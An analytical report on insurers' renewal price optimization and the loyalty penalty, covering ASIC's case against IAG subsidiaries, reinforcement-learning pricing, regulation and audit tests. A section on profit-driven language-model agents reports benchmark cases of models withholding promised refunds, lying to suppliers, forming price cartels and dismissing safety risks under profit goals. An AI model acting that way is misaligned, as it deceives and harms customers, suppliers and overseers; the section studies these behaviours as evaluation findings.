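ASIC alleges that the insurers used the demand model to give smaller percentage increases to customers who were less likely to renew at higher prices, and larger increases to those who were more likely to. A loyal customer could then get a discount on a premium that the insurer had raised because they were likely to renew.

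Suppose two customers cost the same to insure and both had an initial premium of A$1,000 last year. One is fairly new and gets no discount, and the other gets 10% off for loyalty. The insurer needs an average increase of 6.5%, so it raises the newer customer's initial premium by 3% and the loyal customer's by 10%.

| | Newer customer | Loyal customer | Loyal customer if both increases were 6.5% |
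|---|---|---|---|
| Initial premium | A$1,030 | A$1,100 | A$1,065 |
| Loyalty discount | None | A$110 | A$106.50 |
| Renewal premium | A$1,030 | A$990 | A$958.50 |

The loyal customer still pays less than the newer one, but the larger increase has cancelled about 30% of the discount. If the insurer repeats these increases the following year, the loyal customer will pay A$1,089 and the newer one about A$1,061. The loyal customer's renewal documents will still show a 10% discount, worth A$121.

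### Loyalty as an input to the demand model

According to ASIC, the facts that earned a customer a discount were also inputs to the demand model. For SGIO and SGIC, the inputs included the age of the home policy, the number of consecutive years the customer had held any policy with the brand, the number of policies held and, at times, the amount of the Loyalty Discount. For RACV, they included years of membership, years with the home policy and whether the customer got the multi-policy discount. ASIC has dropped an earlier allegation that the amount of RACV's membership discount was also an input.

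The insurers had chosen the inputs they considered most statistically significant, and a discount could plausibly be one of them. The insurer offers the discount to persuade customers to stay. A customer who leaves loses it, so a rival has to beat the discounted price. Customers with large discounts may therefore renew even after a substantial increase. A demand model fitted to their renewals can capture this pattern as a willingness to accept higher prices, and the optimizer can then raise their initial premiums.

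ASIC's case covers three versions of the model, which went live in August 2017, in January 2020 and on September 6, 2021. ASIC alleges that the models tended to rate long-standing customers as more likely to renew at higher prices, and that these customers received, or may have tended to receive, larger percentage increases.

The allegations are weaker for the third version. In successive drafts of its claim, ASIC has made exceptions for that version covering:

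- the prediction that long-standing SGIO customers were more likely to renew
- the larger increases for long-standing SGIO and SGIC customers
- the larger increases for long-standing RACV members whose policies covered only buildings

ASIC's *Third Further Amended Originating Process* (2025) also appears to end one of the SGIO and SGIC claims on September 5, 2021, the last day of the second version.

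The insurers have said in a separate case that the demand models stopped using several measures of loyalty after that date, which may explain the exceptions. But ASIC's claim about RACV members runs until August 2023. If ASIC is right about the later period, the models may have kept identifying loyal members through other inputs, just as tenure could stand in for price sensitivity in the earlier hypothetical example.

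### What the insurers allegedly did not know

The experts who testified against Allstate in California accused it of using what it knew about loyal customers to choose their discounts. ASIC instead alleges that IAG's subsidiaries did not know "whether, or the extent to which" the loyalty inputs affected individual customers' premiums. It argues that the subsidiaries knew what the demand model was for and unreasonably failed to check that it did not cancel out the discounts.

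The insurers' own description of the system shows why they might not have known. According to the *Defence* (2025) the insurers filed in the separate case in the Supreme Court of Victoria, the demand models may have used about 50 to 80 factors at a time. Each initial premium depended on cost models, the demand model, limits on price changes, business judgment and the characteristics of the other policies in the optimization.

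Because of that last element, even someone who fully understood the demand model could not tell how loyalty affected one customer's premium. An optimizer that has to reach a target for the whole portfolio may raise a customer's premium because other customers have become more likely to leave. An analyst could measure the effect of ten years' loyalty by rerunning the whole calculation as if the customer had joined last year and comparing the two premiums.

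Testing the discount software and the optimizer separately would not reveal the problem, because each does what it is supposed to do. In the invented example, the discount software subtracts 10%, reducing A$1,100 to A$990, and the optimizer finds a profitable set of increases that average 6.5%. But a customer may reasonably understand a 10% loyalty discount to mean paying 10% less than they would without their loyalty. Neither part calculates what the customer would otherwise have paid, so neither can detect that the discount has shrunk.

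This kind of mistake is easier to make if one team designs the discounts and another builds the optimizer. Emails quoted by Rofe (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited*, show that an IAG pricing executive did ask colleagues in June 2019 whether they were confident that the target increases in their renewal optimization models took account of "discounts and changes in discounts". By then, the first model in ASIC's case had been live for almost two years.

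The next day, the executive wrote that it sounded like an issue of customers not receiving full discounts, but added, "I don't fully understand your description". The emails show that the answer was not obvious to a senior person in pricing, but because they covered several pricing problems, including cupping, they do not prove that the executive had identified the one ASIC alleges.

An untested system might still deliver every discount in full, and ASIC says only that some customers paid, or may have paid, more than they should have. One of its arguments is that the insurers had no reasonable grounds for their promises. That depends on what the insurers had checked at the time, so ASIC may be able to win on this argument without proving how much any one customer overpaid.

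Measuring the loss would also be harder than in the cupping case, where the algorithm had calculated the promised premium before replacing it, giving a clear basis for refunds. With renewal optimization, someone would first have to decide what the initial premium would otherwise have been. In the invented example, the loyal customer lost A$31.50 if the alternative was a 6.5% increase for everyone, or A$63 if it was the newer customer's 3% increase.

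### The insurers' answer and the customers' class action

Insurance News' *Court hears regulator's case against IAG* reported that IAG contested ASIC's allegations at trial. IAG's most detailed public answer comes from a class action that customers brought against the same two subsidiaries in the Supreme Court of Victoria. The class action covers the brands in ASIC's case and NRMA. It includes people who renewed home or contents policies between May 2018 and May 2024, or between December 2018 and December 2024 for NRMA. The customers allege that higher base premiums cancelled some or all of their loyalty discounts, and that this was misleading and unconscionable. The court combined two separate claims in March 2025.

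In the Supreme Court of Victoria filing, the insurers admit that they used demand models in pricing renewals, and that until September 5, 2021, the inputs included years with the insurer and the number of policies held. They did not use the resulting prices for policies they considered a flood risk. All except RACV also excluded cases of hardship. The insurers say they stopped using the process for SGIO and SGIC around December 2022, and for NRMA and RACV in October or November 2023.

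They deny misleading anyone. One of their main arguments is that the demand model was only one of several inputs to the price. That is probably true, but it does not answer the accusation, because a single input can still raise loyal customers' premiums.

The insurers' point about constraints is stronger. They say they limited price changes for some groups of customers, including groups based on years with the insurer. Such limits could have protected loyal customers from the demand model. If the loyal customer's increase in the invented example had been limited to 4%, the renewal premium would have been A$936, which is less than under equal increases. But the insurers did not say how strict the limits were, or whether they were stricter for long-standing customers. So evidence that the model rated loyal customers as likely to stay does not by itself show that they got larger increases.

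The two sides also disagree about what the insurers promised. One plaintiff, an SGIO customer, received renewal documents that broke down the premium and included the line "Less 12.5% Loyalty Discount". If the insurer promised only to subtract 12.5% from whatever initial premium it had chosen, it kept its promise. ASIC argues that an insurer making such statements also promised not to use the customer's loyalty or likelihood of renewing in a way that might offset the discount. The insurers deny that the similar statements in the class action meant this.

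A customer would struggle to choose between these readings from the documents alone, because the documents did not mention the demand model. Under the narrow reading, a customer would learn almost nothing from the discount, since an insurer could double the initial premium and then offer 50% off.

### A report that ASIC could not use

IAG investigated its pricing after the 2019 warning, and in June 2020 an actuary on loan from a consulting firm completed a technical report on one of the problems. ASIC wanted to use the report at trial. IAG had shown it to ASIC under a confidentiality agreement but maintained that it was protected by legal professional privilege, which covers confidential communications made mainly to obtain legal advice.

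ASIC argued that the report had other, equally important purposes, including defining a pricing problem and helping the compliance team. In February 2026, Rofe ruled for the insurers. IAG's lawyers had said they could not advise on whether the company had broken the law until someone explained the pricing system to them. The actuary worked in a secure room, marked drafts as privileged and had instructions not to write on whiteboards that others could see.

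The insurers had also offered the judge other privileged documents to support their claim, without letting ASIC rely on or challenge them. Rofe refused to read those documents because doing so would have been unfair to ASIC.

The report might have helped show what the insurers knew. ASIC had demanded any reports on how far renewal optimization affected premiums and loyalty discounts, and IAG listed this one in response. The judgment does not describe the report's findings, so the public cannot tell whether it measured the effect. If it did, it would undermine the claim that the insurers did not know about the effect, at least after June 2020, and raise the question of why they kept using the second version of the demand model for more than a year afterward.

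The ruling protects only the report, so ASIC could still use other evidence about the pricing models. But it means an insurer can study how its algorithm treats customers and keep the study out of court if it commissioned the study mainly to get legal advice.

### Pricing promises at other insurers

IAG's internal review extended well beyond these two cases. In a June 2022 letter quoted by Rofe, the company said it had refunded about A$179 million on more than 2.1 million policies. It expected the total to reach A$380 million on about 4 million policies. The work involved up to 300 people at various stages, and IAG estimated the administrative cost at A$115 million, or about 30 cents for every dollar of expected refunds.

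Other insurers had similar problems. In June 2023, ASIC published *When the price is not right*, which describes pricing failures that general insurers found after ASIC told them to review their practices. It also sets out standards for designing and advertising discounts so that customers receive them in full. According to ASIC, by August 2023 insurers were repaying more than A$815 million to over 5.6 million customers, or roughly A$145 each, for failures they had reported since 2018. These totals cover many kinds of pricing failure, and ASIC did not say how many involved demand models.

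ASIC has also sued several other insurers over how they described their prices:

- **RACQ:** ASIC sued in 2023 over discounts on optional cover, and again in September 2025 over allegedly misleading price comparisons in half a million renewal documents. In the later case, the court will decide liability before any penalty, under the Federal Court of Australia's *Order* (2026).
- **QBE:** ASIC alleged in October 2024 that the company had misled customers about the value of discounts on some of its products.
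- **Auto & General:** ASIC (2026) alleges that advertisements for its Budget Direct brand misrepresented discounts to millions of consumers.

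## Pricing systems that learn from profit without a separate demand model

In its case against IAG's subsidiaries, ASIC could name the demand model and list the measures of loyalty that went into it. An insurer could also set prices without a demand model by using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn higher rewards. If the actions are prices and the reward is profit, the program can learn to charge inert customers more without estimating how sensitive anyone is to price.

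### How a record of profits replaces the demand model

Take the invented insurer whose customers each cost $800, and suppose it knows nothing about demand. It offers each renewal at $900 or $1,050, chosen by coin toss, and records the profit, which is zero if the customer leaves. It keeps separate averages for long-standing and newer customers. With the mix of shoppers and inert customers from the earlier tenure example, the averages would be:

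| | Average profit at $900 | Average profit at $1,050 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-standing customers | $96 | $180 |
| Newer customers | $82 | $23 |

The program picks the price with the higher average in each row, so it charges long-standing customers $1,050 and newer ones $900. These are almost the prices the insurer reached earlier with full knowledge of demand, even though the program contains no elasticity variable, renewal curve or predicted chance of leaving.

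A rule that forbids pricing by elasticity is hard to apply to these systems because they have no obvious elasticity estimate to prohibit. A regulator could reasonably argue that the average profits they learn from already reflect how customers react to price, since everyone who leaves counts as zero, but that is harder to argue than pointing to a forbidden input. A rule like Virginia's, which compares price differences with cost differences, applies equally to systems with and without a separate demand model.

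Real insurers have too many kinds of customer to keep an average for each. They would instead train a function, often a neural network, that takes a customer's details (the state) and returns a price (the action).

### Two simulated insurers

Two studies applied this approach to synthetic customers. Günther and colleagues trained a pricing rule for travel insurance using their method for reusing random price tests. In *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues worked with staff at the British insurer esure on motor insurance quotes for new customers.

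| | Travel insurance | Motor insurance |
|---|---|---|
| State | Six details, including ticket price and length of trip | 16 details, from age to credit risk data |
| Action | Raise or cut the profit loading by up to 20% in the training data | Multiply a benchmark premium by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Reward | Profit if the customer buys, otherwise zero | Expected profit in the first year |
| Training data | 20 sets of one million randomly priced quotes | Five million quotes based on 28,000 synthetic customers |
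| Constraints | A limited range of prices | A limited range of prices |
| Result | The neural network came closest to the best possible profit | The main system beat every alternative except one with perfect market information |

Both studies judged their systems by profit and did not compare the markups different customers would pay. But the mathematics of the travel study's simulation shows which customers would pay more.

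The simulated travelers had price elasticities, which the neural network never received. Let E be the percentage change in a traveler's chance of buying for each 1% change in the loading, and let a be the change in the loading. The insurer's expected profit is then proportional to (1 + E × a) × (1 + a), and the most profitable change is

a = −(1 + E) / (2E).

A traveler with an elasticity of −2 should get a 25% cut in the loading, and one with an elasticity of −0.8 should get a 12.5% increase. The best change depends only on elasticity, apart from limits on prices and on the chance of buying. The network therefore had to use details such as the ticket price to identify less price-sensitive travelers and get close to the best possible profit. Günther and colleagues attribute its advantage to capturing complicated patterns in elasticity that the simpler methods missed. When they removed those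 patterns from the simulation, all the methods did about equally well.

The dollar amounts in the simulation are weak evidence about real customers. Insuring a traveler with a $1,000 ticket costs $100, and the normal premium is $105, which includes a $5 loading. Raising the loading by 20% adds only $1 to the premium but cuts the most price-sensitive travelers' chance of buying by 80%.

The motor insurance study still used a demand model during training. Customers accept only about 2% of quotes on comparison websites, so a program that learned from individual sales would receive a reward of zero almost every time. Treetanthiploet and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of a sale from past quotes and multiplied it by the profit to get the reward. The finished pricing rule sets a price from a customer's details without using a demand model. A regulator who examined only the finished rule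 could miss the demand model used to train it.

Treetanthiploet and colleagues also trained a version that learned from simulated sales instead, and it performed worse. This disadvantage would be smaller at renewal, where most customers accept. An insurer could therefore do without a demand model most easily at renewal, which is also where inert customers pay more. They cite an earlier study by Krasheninnikova and colleagues that applied reinforcement learning to renewals.

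Each simulated motor customer's chance of buying depended only on how the quote compared with competitors' prices, so the simulation included no customer inertia. The system could still learn to charge more to people with few good alternatives. It had no access to competitors' prices when it quoted, but it could learn which kinds of customer tended to get high quotes elsewhere. If two drivers cost the same to insure and other companies would charge one £600 and the other £800, the system could make more profit by charging the second driver more.

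Treetanthiploet and colleagues used first-year profit as the reward partly because longer forecasts are uncertain. An insurer that instead used the customer's value over several years could teach the system to offer the low first-year prices described earlier. In Britain, the ceiling on renewal prices now limits what an insurer could gain from this.

*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) simulates markets for insurance and consumer credit, and uses reinforcement learning to choose the financial incentives that a regulator offers firms. The aim is to shrink differences between population groups in how many people opt out of the market. This measure of fairness would miss the loyalty penalty, because inert customers pay more when they stay, and a market with no gap in opting out could still overcharge them.

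### Language models told to make money

Companies can also give a profit goal to an agent built on a language model. The agent takes instructions in plain language and can negotiate with suppliers, order stock and set prices. The best-known tests of such agents come from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. These tests involve shops, so they are not evidence about how insurers behave, but they show what some models do when they are scored only on money.

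Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The model's score drops when it pays a refund, but there is no direct penalty for breaking a promise to pay one.

BusinessDay reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sold a customer an expired chocolate bar, agreed to a refund and then withheld it. The model later wrote approvingly of the hundreds of dollars it had saved. It finished with about $8,017, compared with about $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Inc., Andon Labs also listed price collusion and "taking advantage of a player in a desperate situation" among the model's conduct.

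Among later models, Opus 4.7 also denied refunds, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat it using "clean tactics" in a version where models compete, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That description came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was citing Andon Labs but had an interest in the result. If the description is accurate, an agent could win without cheating customers.

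Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.8, showed more restraint and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that earlier Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and did not do the other two things.

The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

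Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found that none of the newer models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol earned the most, an average of $14,428, and kept goods it had not paid for. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5 did.

Some models cheated customers and others with much the same goal did not, so the goal alone does not determine how a model behaves. These incidents also differ from a loyalty penalty because they involve refunds, suppliers and rivals rather than higher prices for customers who are unlikely to leave.

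### Whether the wording of the instruction matters

Opus 4.6's instructions in Vending-Bench were to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. This could be read as permission to break promises, so withholding the refund may have been partly obedience. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in the company's office for about a month, with the milder instruction "Your task is to generate profits from it". But the model and setting also differed, so comparing the two experiments cannot show how the wording affected behavior.

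Another approach is to put limits in the rules. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. The rules require easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and forbid unsolicited sales messages, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, and each business started with $1,000. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Several of the other businesses had four sales or fewer, which is too few to show whether the refund rule worked.

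*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a controlled test of customer service agents handling refunds, in which only the instruction changes. The neutral instruction is to resolve the request "accurately and per policy". A second gives the agent a private goal of avoiding a cash refund "by any means available to you", and a third explicitly orders deception. The second does not mention deception, though "by any means" comes close to inviting it.

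*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested a much milder instruction in 3,600 trials with eight models from 2025. Each model played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. It read an ambiguous report, such as one about rising workplace accidents, in which an in-house expert played down the risk. It then judged how serious the problem was and whether the board needed to know.

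In some trials, the models received an added paragraph that made profitability the primary objective and told them neither to raise routine matters nor to miss serious risks. With this paragraph, the share of trials in which the models recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, and the share in which they dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. Dismissals rose by more than 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but hardly changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.

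So then removed the warning about what to report and tested different objectives on four models:

| Objective | Change in dismissals, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Profit | +8.3 | 0.011 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Safety only | +0.6 | 0.93 |

Adding safety to the profit goal may have helped a little, but the difference between 8.3 and 6.4 is too small to be sure. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to rely on a second goal stated in general terms.

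Giving the models only a safety goal did not make them more cautious, which So treats as important evidence that they were doing more than following instructions. But the models may already have been giving safety about as much weight as they would if asked to, in which case the instruction would have changed little.

The study shows that a few ordinary words about profit can change some models' assessments of the same evidence, even without instructions to ignore risks. It did not involve customers or prices.

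### When the company wants the extra profit

AI researchers call it "specification gaming" when a system satisfies its stated goal in a way its designer did not intend. According to So, the dismissed safety warnings are an example, because a company that asks for profit does not mean to ask for warnings to be dismissed and would not endorse it.

The withheld refunds fit the description fairly well. A shop owner who asks for a high bank balance probably also wants to keep customers and obey the law, but the benchmark's score leaves out both and covers only one year. If ASIC is right about IAG's subsidiaries, their pricing fits too, because the optimizer's goal didn't include the promised loyalty discounts.

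But the comparison does not fit an ordinary loyalty penalty. An insurer that asks for profit and gets it from inert customers has got what it asked for, and may be pleased. The result conflicts with what customers expect and regulators require, but neither group wrote the objective, so making the software follow the insurer's wishes more faithfully would not resolve the conflict.

The insurer also has less reason to look for the problem when inert customers keep paying a markup, because the resulting profit looks like success. If software instead drives away an insurer's most valuable customers, as in Miller and Moulder's example, profits may eventually fall and someone will investigate.

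It is also harder to establish what a company knew when its pricing system learns from profit. A company that builds a demand model has to decide to estimate how customers react to prices, and that decision tends to leave records. If it trains a system on profit instead, it might not know that the system charges inert customers more. Under California's definition of price optimization, an insurer could argue that it never took willingness to pay into account. The state could answer that the insurer did so by rewarding a program for every higher price a customer accepts.

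### What Texas asks of insurers that use AI

Regulators could avoid some of this argument by asking insurers what their systems maximize. In its June 2026 bulletin on AI, the Texas Department of Insurance tells insurers to expect questions about governance, risk management, data and privacy protections, and internal controls, but it does not specifically ask what their systems maximize. It also encourages insurers to test for errors and bias, and extends its expectations to outside companies that work with them.

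An insurer could answer all of those questions fully without mentioning that its pricing system's reward is profit. But the department says it may ask about any specific use of AI, and it plans to monitor AI through examinations and product filings, so it could ask about the reward.

The bulletin is stricter about human review. If an insurer uses AI to make a "consequential decision", the department expects a person to review and agree with the decision before the insurer acts on it. The bulletin does not define the term or specify whether it includes each renewal price. Even if it does, a reviewer who looks at one customer at a time would probably see nothing wrong with a premium of $1,050. The problem is visible only when the reviewer compares that customer with another who also costs $800 to insure but pays $900.

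The laws listed in the bulletin leave a similar gap. One prohibits insurers from refusing or limiting coverage because of characteristics such as race, age or disability, but it doesn't directly cover charging more to someone who rarely shops around. Another requires rates to be "just, fair, reasonable, and adequate", which is broad enough to cover a loyalty penalty but includes no test for identifying one. The department's September bulletin on price optimization addresses the practice more directly, but to apply it to a system trained on profit, the department would still have to show that factors unrelated to risk or expense influenced the price, even if every input also helps predict claims.

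## What a specification should state and an audit should test

A pricing system that learns from profit can charge inert customers more even if it uses no forbidden inputs and no one instructed it to. To prevent this, an insurer or its regulator has to decide in advance which prices are acceptable, express that decision in terms software can follow, and then test the prices customers receive.

### Four kinds of rule

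A rule can forbid certain inputs, forbid certain purposes, limit the resulting prices or change the objective. The invented insurer from the earlier example shows how much each kind of rule achieves. Each customer costs it $800, and it has two shoppers for every inert customer. With no rule, it charges shoppers $900 and inert customers $1,050.

A regulator can quickly check whether an insurer's list of inputs includes elasticity estimates. But if a rule forbids those estimates, the insurer can price by tenure instead, and the average gap falls only from $150 to $103. If the rule forbids estimating elasticity for any purpose, the insurer will also have trouble finding out which customers are inert, and so whether they pay more.

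A rule against pricing by willingness to pay applies to whatever data the insurer uses, and would remove the extra charge to captive and inert customers if the insurer obeyed it. But to enforce the rule, the regulator needs evidence of why the insurer chose each price, and a program trained to maximize profit may not leave any.

A limit on prices applies whatever the insurer's reasons. The NAIC listed constraints that states could place on optimizers, but each one alone leaves room for charging inert customers more:

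| Constraint | What it still allows |
|---|---|
| Keep each price between the current and indicated rates, and move it toward the indicated one | If everyone now pays $880 and the indicated premium is $960, shoppers pay $900 and inert customers $960 |
| Keep rating factors between the current and indicated ones, within a confidence interval, or consistent in direction with the current ones | Factors from the low end of the range where people shop around, and from the high end elsewhere |
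| Keep variables such as a measure of retention out of the definition of a risk class | Other variables that predict renewal |
| Optimize only classes above a minimum size | Pricing by tenure, since each tenure band in the example holds at least a third of the customers |
| Preserve cost-based differences | $1,050 for everyone, if inert customers are numerous enough |

Changing the objective from profit to retention can even widen the gap. Suppose the insurer tries to keep as many customers as possible while holding the average premium it offers at the present $950. If it cuts the price for 200 shoppers by $1, it keeps about 1.6 more of them. To maintain the average, it raises the price for 100 inert customers by $2 and loses only about 0.7 of them. It repeats this trade until shoppers pay about $891 and inert customers about $1,068, a gap of more than $175. Allstate's defenders stressed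 that its plan maximized retention rather than profit, but in this example inert customers fare worse under retention.

An objective that ignores customers' reactions, such as keeping premiums as close as possible to the indicated ones, avoids this problem, but the insurer can then no longer respond to competition.

### A sample specification

The hypothetical specification below combines the four kinds of rule. The insurer may pursue profit and forecast demand, but its software sets only two numbers, and both apply to everyone.

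| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Objective | Maximize expected profit by choosing a price level, *k*, and a cap on increases, *c*. |
| Premium | A new customer pays *k* × *g*, where *g* is the indicated premium. A renewing customer pays the lower of *k* × *g* and last year's premium × (1 + *c*). Discounts come off afterward, and both premiums in the comparison exclude them. |
| Constraints | *k* stays between 0.95 and 1.05, and *c* between 5% and 15%. The same *k* and *c* apply to every brand and company in the group. Each rating class contains at least 1,000 policies. |
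| Permitted inputs | The cost model uses only variables that predict claims or expenses, and analysts fit it only to claims and expense records. The demand model may forecast total sales and renewals. Nobody may use it to set *g*, draw rating classes or choose discounts. |
| Protected customers | These are people who have renewed at least five times, people aged 65 or over, and people whom other insurers have refused. No group's average markup over expected cost may exceed the overall average by more than one percentage point. |
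| Promises | An advertised discount of 10% makes the final premium at least 10% lower than the same customer would pay without the fact that earned it. |
| Signatures | The chief actuary signs for *g*. One senior executive signs for the final premiums every year and after every change to the system. |

Suppose the indicated premium in the two-group example is $900 and nobody reaches the cap. With two shoppers for every inert customer, the software sets *k* to about 1.013, and everyone pays $912. If the two groups are equal in size, the most profitable single price is $1,050, but the most profitable price the limit on *k* allows is about $924.

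The cap is the same for everyone, so the software cannot give larger increases to customers predicted to stay. But the cap can conflict with a time limit on capping. The NAIC gives three renewals as an example of such a limit, and three increases of 15% compound to about 52%. A customer whose premium should double would still be well below the indicated price, so anyone who adds a time limit has to say whether it or the cap prevails.

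The weakest point of this specification is *g*, because an insurer barred from adding a markup for loyalty could get the same result by overestimating loyal customers' claims. The chief actuary's signature gives one person a reason to prevent this, and the audit has to test for it.

The executive's signature resembles the annual attestation that Britain required from a senior manager until August 2025, when the FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) removed the requirement.

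The NAIC suggested that insurers filing rates in the US attest that the rates are within a reasonable range of the cost-based indications, that the indications are cost-based, and that they come from a sound method. An insurer could truthfully attest to all three and still choose high factors within the range for people who rarely shop around. The NAIC also suggested that an actuary certify that the filing documents every non-cost consideration that affected the rates, which would be harder to sign if the filing hid the use of a demand model.

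### Asking what the system maximizes

An audit begins with the model's objective. The NAIC suggests that regulators ask what a model is meant "to maximize or minimize", under which constraints, and what the minimum and maximum values of each constraint are. It also suggests asking whether the inputs relate to losses, expenses or another aspect of risk, and how finely the output divides customers.

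Its suggested filing requirements would also have an insurer disclose the current, indicated and selected figures, explain each deviation from the indication, justify any difference between prices for new and existing customers, and say whether it used a demand model to select rates.

An insurer's written answers can be true and still mislead. The insurer might truthfully say that its optimizer maximizes retention, even though a manager then picks the most profitable of the 20 sets of prices it proposes. So the auditor also needs the system's settings, any reward the system learns from, and the logs of the runs that led to the final prices.

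The NAIC's newer questionnaire on artificial intelligence, which 12 states were testing in 2026, is weaker on this point. The August draft, in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), asks for a model's purpose and limitations, how the insurer tests the model's output, and when it last did so. It does not ask what the model maximizes, so an insurer could give the purpose only as "renewal pricing". These questions apply only to high-risk models, and the insurer sets the criteria for risk.

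The draft lists price optimization under ratemaking, demand modeling under marketing and retention modeling under underwriting. A regulator who asks only about ratemaking could therefore miss the models that supply the optimizer's predictions. The draft's list of 24 data types includes aerial imagery and voice analysis, but not tenure or past premium changes.

The draft improves on the NAIC's earlier survey of home insurers by counting generalized linear models, and its definitions also cover reinforcement learning. Regulators may add their own questions, so they could reuse the questions from 2015. The working group planned to consider a final version in November 2026.

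### Comparing markups over expected cost

For the next test, the auditor needs the price, expected cost, tenure and predicted chance of renewal for every renewal offer. Completed renewals are not enough, because they exclude customers who refused a high price.

The renewal predictions should assume the same price for everyone, because an optimizer raises inert customers' prices until some start to leave, which makes them look less inert than they are. At the invented insurer's prices, 80% of shoppers and 90% of inert customers renew. If both groups paid $900, 80% of shoppers and more than 99.9% of inert customers would renew.

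The auditor then sorts the offers by tenure, and again by predicted chance of renewal, and compares the average markups:

| How the insurer sets prices | Long-standing vs. newer customers | Likely vs. less likely to stay |
|---|---|---|
| By elasticity | $220 vs. $115 (gap $105) | $250 vs. $100 (gap $150) |
| By tenure | $250 vs. $103 (gap $147) | $220 vs. $117 (gap $103) |
| One price for everyone | $112 vs. $112 (no gap) | $112 vs. $112 (no gap) |

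The gap is largest when the auditor happens to sort by the factor the insurer priced on. An auditor who looked only at tenure would understate the penalty in the first row by 30%.

The NAIC suggested a related report that does not identify any customers. The insurer would file a chart of expected loss ratios (expected claims divided by premium) under its current prices and another under its proposed ones. If the proposed prices spread the ratios further apart, some customers may be subsidizing others more than before. If the $800 in the example were all claims, a change from one price to two would replace a single ratio of about 88% with ratios of 89% and 76%. But if the insurer has charged $900 and $1,050 for years, the two charts will be identical, so comparing each set of prices with the indicated premiums is safer.

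All of this depends on the cost model. If the insurer overestimates the cost of long-standing customers by $100, their average markup in the first row appears to be $120 instead of $220, and the gap almost disappears. The auditor can check for this by comparing predicted and actual claims at each length of tenure, ideally using years the analysts did not use to fit the model. Regulators need the claims data to do this.

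A gap can also come from a technical error or from price-sensitive customers leaving sooner, as Chan and colleagues found in Britain. Comparing averages cannot distinguish between these causes.

### Comparing customers who cost the same

Averages can also differ because one group buys larger policies or lives in different places. To rule this out, the auditor pairs long-standing customers with newer ones who have nearly the same expected cost and bought similar cover through the same channel.

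In the two-group example, any long-standing customer can be validly paired with any newer one. If the insurer prices by elasticity, the long-standing customer pays $150 more in 72% of randomly chosen pairs, the same in 26%, and $150 less in 2%. If it prices by tenure, the long-standing customer pays $147 more in every pair. A difference in every pair suggests tenure itself is a pricing factor, while mixed results suggest the insurer is pricing on something correlated with tenure.

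The auditor should match customers on expected cost rather than on the insurer's own risk profile, which may include tenure or be so detailed that no two customers match. Matching customers whose expected costs are within 2% of each other gives far more pairs. For an $800 policy, their expected costs then differ by at most about $16.

An audit can still miss a penalty when the group is small. Suppose legitimate pricing differences give the gap within pairs a standard deviation of $200. With about 30 pairs, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of $105 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an average gap of $10 with the same probability takes more than 3,000 pairs. Failing to find a small penalty among a few hundred elderly customers in one county is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

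The insurer may reply that the two customers differ in costs that the model leaves out. It should then have to document those costs, which could narrow or widen the unexplained gap. In the earlier example, the cost of winning customers was $12 a year lower for inert customers, so including it would widen the gap from $150 to $162.

### Rerunning the optimizer with equal demand

Matching customers who cost the same to insure can show that loyal ones pay more, but not why. To test whether predictions of customer behavior caused the difference, the auditor reruns the optimizer with the same demand curve for every customer and all other inputs unchanged.

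In the two-group example, the price gap disappears because the customers no longer differ in any way that affects the calculation. The price itself depends on the curve the auditor chooses. It is $900 if everyone responds like a shopper, $1,050 if everyone responds like an inert customer, and $912 if everyone has the portfolio's average response. To see who gains whichever curve is used, the auditor can keep the average premium unchanged. Everyone's price is then $950, so inert customers pay $100 less and shoppers pay $50 more.

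Real customers have very different premiums, so the common curve should depend on the percentage difference from the indicated premium. With a curve in dollars, a $50 increase would have the same predicted effect on a $400 policy as on a $4,000 one.

Any pattern that remains in the rerun comes from something other than predicted differences between customers. This test could have settled the question about Allstate's Maryland plan. If the largest increases had still fallen on the most expensive policies, the cause would have been the revenue target or the limits on price changes, rather than the company's predictions about who would leave.

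If a system has no separate demand model, the auditor has no demand curve to replace, but can shuffle the customers' details among records with the same expected cost and retrain the system. In the invented program that tried two prices at random, long-standing and newer customers then both bring in about $87 on average at $900 and $75 at $1,050, so the program offers everyone $900.

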